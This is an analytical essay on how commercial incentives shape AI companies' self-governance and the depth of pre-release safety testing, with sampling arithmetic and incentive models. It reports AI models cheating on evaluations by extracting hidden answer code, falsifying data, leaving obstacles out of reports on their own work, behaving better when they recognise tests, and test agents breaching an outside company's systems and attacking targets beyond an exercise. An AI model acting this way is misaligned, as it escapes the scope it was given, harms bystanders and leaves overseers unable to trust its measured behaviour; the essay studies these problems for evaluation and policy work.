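# How commercial incentives weaken AI companies' self-governance and shape the depth of safety testing

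## What AI companies promise, test and decide for themselves

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write prose and computer code and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Companies that train and sell these models include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. They test models before release because a capable model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, or could do damage that nobody asked for. The companies largely decide for themselves how long to test, which outsiders to give access, what to do about a bad result and what to publish.

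Under self-governance, an AI company writes its own safety rules, applies them and can change them, and no outside body can enforce them. Critics argue that commercial interest is likely to push the company to test and report less than the public would want, because testing takes money and time, the company keeps the revenue from an early release, and people outside the company bear part of the harm if the model proves dangerous. Judging that claim requires knowing who does what between training and release to customers.

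### From training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, in two versions called Astra and Sol, and in the same week published a description of its whole procedure for taking a model from research to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the procedure into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without live internet access. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work before the company releases it to customers. The company requires a safety review before each step.

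One common form of testing is the capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous. For instance, OpenAI tested how far GPT-6.2 could speed up AI research by giving it code and logs from failed experiments and asking what caused the failures. Another test of this ability required the model to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model. The result is usually a score, which staff compare with a threshold.

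Red teaming (also called adversarial testing) means deliberately attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. Red teamers look for ways to make the model or its safeguards fail, while a capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best. For example, a model might be able to answer advanced biology questions but refuse every request for help making a weapon, until a red teamer finds wording that gets past its safeguards. In its account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested an earlier model, GPT-4o, before its launch. They had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months.

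Companies also have third-party evaluators test their models' capabilities, with whatever access the company grants. For GPT-6.2, these included the British government's AI Security Institute and the firm Irregular on cyberattacks, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research on biology. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biological tests showed little change from the previous model, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cyberattacks, the British institute placed Astra at the frontier, while Irregular measured no improvement. Such differences are normal when evaluators use different tests, but they mean that a company's choice of testers affects what it learns about its own product.

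OpenAI's rules for deciding whether to release a model are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Under the second version of this *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in some field of danger until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI put both versions of GPT-6.2 at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and only Astra at High for AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. In its November description of the procedure,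 OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which could be loose drafting or could mean that the company can skip the review.

Companies release a system card, or model card, with the model to report their tests and the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, the three fields of danger and safeguards, and includes a log of later changes. Some of its contents are unflattering to OpenAI. Both versions were more likely than the previous model to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, often a harsh reader of these documents, credited the company for admitting that Astra had reached the self-improvement threshold. However, readers can check only what a company chose to include in a system card, and have hardly any way of noticing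 omissions.

After release, OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and it limits the version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small group of separately approved users. Here too, the company sets the limits, reads the logs and decides when a problem is serious enough to act on.

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

None of the outside tests of GPT-6.2 was an audit, though people often use the two words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An evaluator might report that a model can write working attack code, while an auditor could also check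 whether the company ran the tests it described, whether its leaders overruled staff who recommended a delay, and whether thieves could copy the model. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits and places the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest.

OpenAI moved closer to an audit in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive access to unfinished models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for example, is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. This is much more access than a few weeks with a finished model, but the questions are still set in agreements with the company being examined.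 Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Unlike all of these, safety frameworks are promises about future conduct. METR, which itself evaluates AI models, recorded in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight for halting development. All twelve included a procedure for updating the framework. This is reasonable because knowledge of the dangers changes quickly, but it also lets a company loosen a promise that has become expensive.

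### What was still voluntary at the end of 2026

Legislators had by then made some of this a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But a company with a legal duty to have and follow a framework still decides much of what goes into it. OpenAI keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond them and may define catastrophic risk differently. Those further practices are self-governance in the strict sense. Companies also largely decided for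 themselves how long to test, which outside testers to use and whether to release a model. OpenAI's new assessments rest partly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed voluntarily in September 2026.

### How the companies earn money

AI companies sell subscriptions to individuals, sell businesses either finished products or a service on which to build their own, and in some cases sell advertising. OpenAI relies more on individual subscriptions than Anthropic does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, about 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI also introduced advertising during 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, citing an unnamed person with knowledge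 of the accounts.

Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The two firms have historically counted revenue differently, so the gap between their figures is approximate. Much of Anthropic's business comes from companies that use Claude to write software, and 11,900 of its customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Customers this large want the strongest model now and may move to a rival that has it. But a bank or software firm that has built Claude into its own systems also has good reason to complain when the model misbehaves, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to test more.

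### Incentive, deceit and error

People who argue about AI companies often fail to distinguish between an incentive to test less, an intention to deceive and an honest mistake. A company has the incentive if it makes more money by testing for less time, whatever its staff think about that. Deceit requires someone to know of a fault and hide it. An honest mistake happens when people try to test properly but misjudge what that requires.

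The same event can be described as a mistake or as a result of a company's priorities. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI presents the breach as a lesson that sandboxing alone could not contain highly capable models, which is an account of a mistake. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called it one of 80 incidents and alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. That allegation is about priorities. No court had yet tested it, and it could be true even if nobody at OpenAI lied.

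The claim that commercial interest weakens testing can be true even if everyone involved is honest. A manager may sincerely believe that two weeks of testing are enough, and believe it more easily because a third week would be costly. The claim is therefore easier to support, since nobody has to prove what an executive knew, but harder to confirm from a single case. If testers made unbiased errors, some models would get too much testing and others too little, whereas a commercial incentive should push the errors towards too little. Even that pattern would not be conclusive, because people also overlook dangers they have never thought of, and would do so at a charity too.

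### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI company bears only part of the harm that its model may cause.
2. Each day of testing costs the company money or market position.
3. The company can rewrite the rules that are supposed to restrain it.
4. The company chooses the testers and controls what happens to their findings, meaning any results that bear on whether the model is safe to release.
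5. Outsiders cannot easily tell deep testing from shallow.

Therefore, left to itself, the company will test and disclose less than the public would want.

A company has a motive to test too little because it pays for every day of delay but is responsible for only part of any harm, so it collects only some of the benefit of testing. The argument's other premises explain why nothing corrects this. The company can revise its own promises, independent testers work on terms it has agreed to, and customers could pay more for a thoroughly tested model only if they could recognise one. The argument weakens if even one of these three checks works well. It concludes only that a company will test less than an informed public would choose, which could be true even of a company that spends more on testing than firms in most other industries.

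Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing includes 93 pages of risks, and in it the company acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence of indifference, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it does show how narrow a company's formal accounting of harm can be, because a prospectus covers harm to other people mainly when it could lead to a lawsuit, a new regulation or a lost customer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information.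 They add that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

AI companies do sometimes accept delays for safety or security. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. These examples show that companies don't always release as soon as they can, but they don't refute the argument in the five premises, because a company can accept some delay and still accept too little. OpenAI's stricter requirements also followed a public breach, when its reputation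 and its dealings with government were at stake, so it is hard to know how much delay it would have accepted otherwise. Anthropic's position is more ambiguous. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may be more cautious in practice than it tells its shareholders.

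## What makes safety testing deep or shallow

Testing depth is how likely a round of testing is to find a model's serious faults. Showing that a company tests too little requires some measure of this depth. Hours and numbers of tests are poor measures, since a team can spend a month on questions that any model would pass. Depth depends on how long the testers have, what they can see and change, how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, which dangers they look for, and whether they test the version that customers will get.

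### The parts of testing depth

The testing window is the time testers have with a model before the company decides whether to release it. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It argues that testers with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that broke down. By contrast, red teamers had several months with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with that model and could read its reasoning on only two of them.

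Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets testers train it further on their own examples. White-box access lets testers inspect and change all the internal calculations. Even black-box access can be good if the company also supplies a version without safeguards, because a model with safeguards may refuse a task it is able to do. METR (2026) had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, together with the final version and its unedited reasoning. Many testers get much less access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that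 researchers often share a single interface with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large test.

Effort matters because poor prompts or the wrong tools can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) switches off developers' filters against cyberattacks and gives models internet access to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. This carries its own risks. In July 2026, the institute's security monitoring caught data leaving one of its test systems through the anonymity network Tor. A shallow test might run a public benchmark with basic prompts and treat a low score as proof that the model lacks the ability. Charnock and colleagues also warn about developers who report results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

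Testers also have to choose which dangers to look for. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies mostly test with a typical adult user in mind. They cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug, advice that most adults would have ignored. OpenAI did better with Astra, testing it separately for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. But dependence on a chatbot can build up over months, and Williams and Scurrell argue that no fixed set of test questions can detect such dependence before release.

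A test result may not apply to the product if the company changes the model after the test. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo got an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a copy saved during training) on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developer's, without substantial further experiments. Giving testers the final version can conflict with giving them a long window, because a company may keep changing the model during the 20 business days. Even an unchanged model can end up in a different product. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents that run all the time on the same model.

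### How many tests it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, and testers try *n* conversations picked at random. Each conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of not showing the fault, so the testers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, testers who try 1,000 will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need about 30,000 conversations. As a rule of thumb, they need three divided by *p*.

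A fault that affects one in 10,000 conversations would appear about 10,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations, or about once every nine seconds. A company could run 1,000 tests, see nothing wrong and report the result honestly, and its customers would still encounter the fault almost immediately.

A safety test can miss rare misbehavior if it has too few runs. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. So as models behave better, the number of runs that was enough for earlier models can become too small.

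OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by using far more conversations. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) studied this method with about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula given earlier, a test of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in ten million. At 100 million conversations a day, that fault would still occur about ten times daily.

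The formula also requires testers to recognise every fault. Another model usually has to check this many conversations, and if it flags only half of the faulty answers, testers need 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000. The simulation can also differ from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed off calculations as web searches 21 times as often after release as they had forecast, mainly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones.

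Small differences in the test itself can matter just as much. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test of a hundred runs would almost certainly have revealed the behaviour with the first wording, but would have missed it about two times in three with the second.

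The assumption of random sampling fails for attackers, because they look for the conversations most likely to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a particular prompt produces a harmful answer. If *n* prompts have the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). Much of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If one prompt in a million works half the time, a random sample of 30,000 has only about a 3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it or publish it. Attackers can also repeat weaker prompts until they work. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

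Jones and colleagues estimate the risk in a large set of prompts by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a much smaller test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is useful, but their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers the way a real attacker would. Red teamers adapt, and can find failures in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for years. But when they find none, nobody can calculate how often the model fails, because the result depends on the red teamers' skill and persistence.

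### What depth costs in 2026

Routine tests are cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) through eight standard benchmarks at about $800 in model usage fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of a single software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and developers may repeat such a run dozens of times.

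Larger samples cost more. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents come into conflict while using computers, cost $11,737 to run on ten models. Adding GPT-6 Astra would cost an estimated $3,003 for 600 rounds, or about $5 a round. At that rate, 30,000 rounds would cost about $150,000. That is a serious expense for a small non-profit evaluator, but OpenAI, with reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, takes in that much about every two minutes.

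These figures don't include the people who write the tasks, read the results and work out whether a strange answer matters. The company's staff also have to set up secure access and supervise outside testers, and Charnock and colleagues point out that few employees may have the experience or the time.

The best test material can be even more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed his concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet,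 a cheaper approach that would put other people at much greater risk.

Better methods can save some of this money. UK AISI has published optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. EarlyEval predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so testers can stop early. Neither method removes the need for many runs when faults are rare, since testers who have not yet seen a fault still have to keep looking.

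### How testing can fail without a commercial motive

Safety tests can also give weak results for reasons other than commercial pressure. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not measure its abilities reliably. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. More days of testing with the same tasks would probably have helped little, because the tasks had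 loopholes.

Tests also become less useful once every model scores close to 100%, because they can no longer show which model is safer or more capable. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Replacing such a test takes new ideas as well as money.

More troublingly, models recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. This is good evidence that recognising a test causes better behaviour, at least in o3, because the researchers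 changed the reasoning and kept the task the same.

The evidence from other models is less clear. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous task anyway.

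Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo reports that when Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test-awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for test-awareness in the written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5, but as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, it may have noticed less or concealed more. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that companies should narrow their safety claims once they know that testing changes a model's behaviour. A company could then say that its model behaved well under the test conditions, but not that it will do so with customers.

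UK AISI sells no models, yet when it tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for sabotage of safety research, it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. Commercial incentives therefore can't be the only reason safety tests are limited. UK AISI had earlier removed most of the clues from its test environments by making them more realistic, but models could still recognise an alignment test from the task itself. OpenAI had more success replaying ordinary conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, while it classified traditional tests as tests almost every time.

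The best way to tell whether the company's terms or the test method made testing shallow would be to keep the model and the tests the same and change only what the company controls, such as time and access. If evaluators get clearer results with four weeks and deeper access than they did with three days, the terms were at fault. If the results stay just as unclear, the method is probably at fault. Apollo's test of Astra can't separate the two causes as it stands, because Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence both because the window was short and because Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did.

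Even if limited time or access clearly made testing shallower, that would not prove a commercial motive. Deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or copy its design, so a company may have a good security reason to refuse it. Records of the decision would help establish the motive, especially if they showed that the company shortened a test to meet a launch date, or refused outsiders a method that its own staff used when a secure arrangement was available. Commercial pressure can also combine with other causes. When an old test stops working, for example, a company has to pay for a better one or release the model on weaker evidence, and commercial pressure can influence that choice.

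### Two hard cases

A short automated test can be deeper than a long manual one for some faults and shallower for others. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran a single simulated task 30,000 times, including control runs, and could measure a fault that appeared in fewer than one in 500 ordinary runs. Ten experts typing questions for two months would struggle to match that, but they could notice and follow up a kind of harm that the automated test wasn't programmed to detect. Reports that companies have cut their testing time are not enough to show that testing became shallower, because automation may have made up for the lost days.

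The definition also falls short when a company's own staff use a model before anyone has tested it for release. A thorough test may then protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company. METR's 2025 *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that thieves could steal such a model, employees could misuse it, or it could sabotage research by itself. The paper recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that Astra-based models must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use.

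Even that may be too late, since the breach of Hugging Face happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could cause damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want outsiders to start testing at that stage. But early testers examine an unfinished model, so the company still has to test the final version. Internal use can improve those later tests. For example, OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

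## Why a company's best level of testing can fall below the public's

External harm is harm that a company's model does to others and that the company does not pay for. If a criminal uses a language model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital loses money and its patients lose treatment. Neither has a contract with the company that made the model, and they may never find out which model the criminal used. By contrast, a paying customer who suffers from a fault can demand a refund or leave, so part of the loss comes back to the company.

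Harm can fall on outsiders first and reach the company later. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the first victim was a bystander. OpenAI later faced stricter requirements, slower releases and a lawsuit from California's attorney general. It would have faced none of these if nobody had traced the breach.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how bearing only part of the harm can shorten a company's testing.

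### How long a company would test

Let *H* be the expected harm if the company releases a model without testing it, calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. Assume each day of testing, including repairs, removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. After *t* days, the expected harm is *H*·e^(−*bt*), where *b* measures how quickly testing reduces harm. If *b* is 0.05, one day of testing removes about 5% of the remaining harm and two weeks remove about half.

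The company pays a share *s* of the harm, through compensation and fines, and loses *c* for every day of delay. Its total expected cost is therefore

*sH*·e^(−*bt*) + *ct*.

Another day of testing is worthwhile for the company as long as it saves more than *c*. The daily saving is *sbH*·e^(−*bt*), which shrinks as testing goes on. The company should stop when the saving has fallen to *c*, which happens at

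*t* = (1/*b*)·ln(*sbH*/*c*).

If *H* is $1 billion, *b* is 0.05, *c* is $2 million and *s* is 0.2, the company tests for about 32 days. The public as a whole bears all of the harm, so its *s* is 1, and at the same daily cost it would want about 64 days of testing. The expected harm at release is $200 million after 32 days and $40 million after 64.

The second 32 days would cost about $64 million in delay and prevent $160 million of expected harm, so they would be worthwhile for society as a whole. But the company would save only a fifth of the $160 million, or $32 million. Continuing would leave it $32 million worse off, so it stops early even if its managers are honest and calculate correctly.

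The gap between the two testing times is (1/*b*)·ln(1/*s*). It doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, because greater danger lengthens both times equally. This doesn't hold if the company bears so little of the harm that even the first day of testing costs it more than it saves. The company then does no testing, which happens in the example when *s* is below 4%.

The gap grows when testing becomes less effective. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that testing models reliably before release had become harder because they more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If *b* falls by half, to 0.025, the company tests for about five more days, while the public would want 37 more.

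The calculation assumes that more days of testing always help, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that extra days achieve little when the tests are flawed. It also treats each day of testing as a day of delay, although a company can run some tests while it is still doing other work to prepare the product. Most importantly, nobody has measured *H*, *b* or *s* for a real model, so the formula can show the direction of the incentive but not how many days of testing any company leaves out.

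### When delay is costly for the public too

The public also loses something when a release is late. Bengio and colleagues point out that people already use these systems in healthcare, scientific research and education, so a delay to a better model postpones some of its benefits. If a day of delay costs society *c*′ in total, the public's best testing time becomes (1/*b*)·ln(*bH*/*c*′). The company stops earlier than that only if *sbH*/*c* is less than *bH*/*c*′, which simplifies to

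*s* < *c*/*c*′.

The company tests too little only when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the cost of delay. In the example, this is no longer true once delay costs society $10 million a day. At $20 million a day, the public would want only 18 days of testing, and a company that tested for 32 days would be too cautious.

| Change to the invented example | Company tests for | Public would want | Expected harm after the company's tests | Expected harm after the public's choice |
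|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 days | 64 days | $200m | $40m |
| Testing works half as fast | 37 days | 101 days | $400m | $80m |
| Company bears 3% of the harm | 0 days | 64 days | $1bn | $40m |
| Delay costs society $10m a day | 32 days | 32 days | $200m | $200m |
| Delay costs society $20m a day | 32 days | 18 days | $200m | $400m |

A social cost of $10 million a day is plausible. A product with a billion users reaches it if each user loses one cent of benefit a day, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. A company of that size would also lose much more than $2 million a day itself, so the ratio between the two losses is what matters. If users receive two-thirds of the value of a new model and the company receives one-third, the company tests too little only if it bears less than a third of the harm.

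However, *c*′ may often be smaller than it looks. Users can keep working with the previous model or a rival's while they wait, so they lose only the new model's improvements. Some of the company's loss also isn't a loss to society, because a customer who switches to a rival takes revenue away from the company but still gets a useful model. If society loses only $500,000 of the company's $2 million a day and users lose nothing else, *c*/*c*′ is 4, and the company would test too little even if it paid for all the harm.

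For ordinary errors, the condition may or may not hold. The argument that companies test too little is stronger for disasters, because a company can pay for only a limited amount of damage.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if courts held a company responsible for every dollar of harm, it couldn't lose more than it has, and the victims would bear the rest. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1 billion, but the disaster could cost far more than the company is worth. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders would bear 15% of such a disaster if they lost everything. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion would bear 0.1%, and by the formula above their company would not test for the danger at all.

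Bankruptcy also affects which kinds of safety work benefit shareholders. They gain if testing makes the disaster less likely, but not if it only reduces the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, because they lose the whole company in both cases.

Victims would probably collect much less than the company's market value, which depends on hopes of future profit that a disaster would destroy. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had $131 billion in cash when it filed its prospectus. The company had also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and owes this money whatever happens to its business. Its suppliers could compete with the victims for whatever was left.

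Insurance could help, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to demand thorough tests. But according to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Governments could instead require the tests by law, but at the end of 2026 companies still largely decided for themselves how long to test.

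The most extreme harms are what Anthropic calls existential risks to humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Liability gives no protection here, because no court would be left to award damages. The people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them a personal reason for caution, apart from revenue and fines. But someone moved only by self-interest would take into account only a few of the eight billion lives at risk.

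### Firms that build on another company's model

Many people use a language model through a product that another firm has built on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically, with one language model provider and at least two downstream firms that compete to sell products based on its model. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

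The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally how much to sell. When the chatbot makes a serious mistake, the firm faces fines or a damaged reputation. The provider faces neither, but it still has a reason to make the model safer, because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them fewer problems.

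A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *d*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *d* is the extra cost from accidents with only minimal training, *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a firm, such as a travel agency, than the firm's own data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

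The provider may invest too little because it pays for all of its safety data but splits the gain with the firms through negotiation. If it receives half of the gain through subscription fees, ρ is 0.5 and the firms also invest, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would benefit from jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

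The downstream firms, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which helps that firm but adds little to the industry's total profit. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. That is still about 3% below the level that maximises profits and consumers' gains together, but firms can exceed that level too if their products are more alike.

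More competition doesn't always lead to more safety, however. When more firms enter the market, each one earns less and aims for less safety training. The model's provider may make up for this by investing more, since its work now benefits more customers. A firm that uses a freely downloadable model generally ends up with less safety training in total, because no provider earns fees by adding more. Yeni Şafak reports that such models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

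Tsoy also finds that shifting existing liability between the provider and the firms would not change how much they invest in safety. If the provider becomes responsible for part of the damage, it charges the firms a higher fee, which it can do because it has contracts with them. The hospital in the earlier example has no contract with either, so its losses affect the price only if one of the companies has to pay for them.

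Accounting for direct harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of safety investment either. A safer model is cheaper for firms to use, so they sell more of the product. If every use carries some harm that training can't remove, the extra sales can cause more harm than the training prevents.

Tsoy's analysis covers errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as safety data grows, but it excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that releasing first gives a company no advantage. Competition between providers therefore lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, a result that might not hold if releasing sooner won customers. The paper is a mathematical argument and does not study real firms. It gives a good reason to expect competition to improve safety when accidents hurt the firm that sells the product, but it cannot address the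 concern that companies race to release dangerous models.

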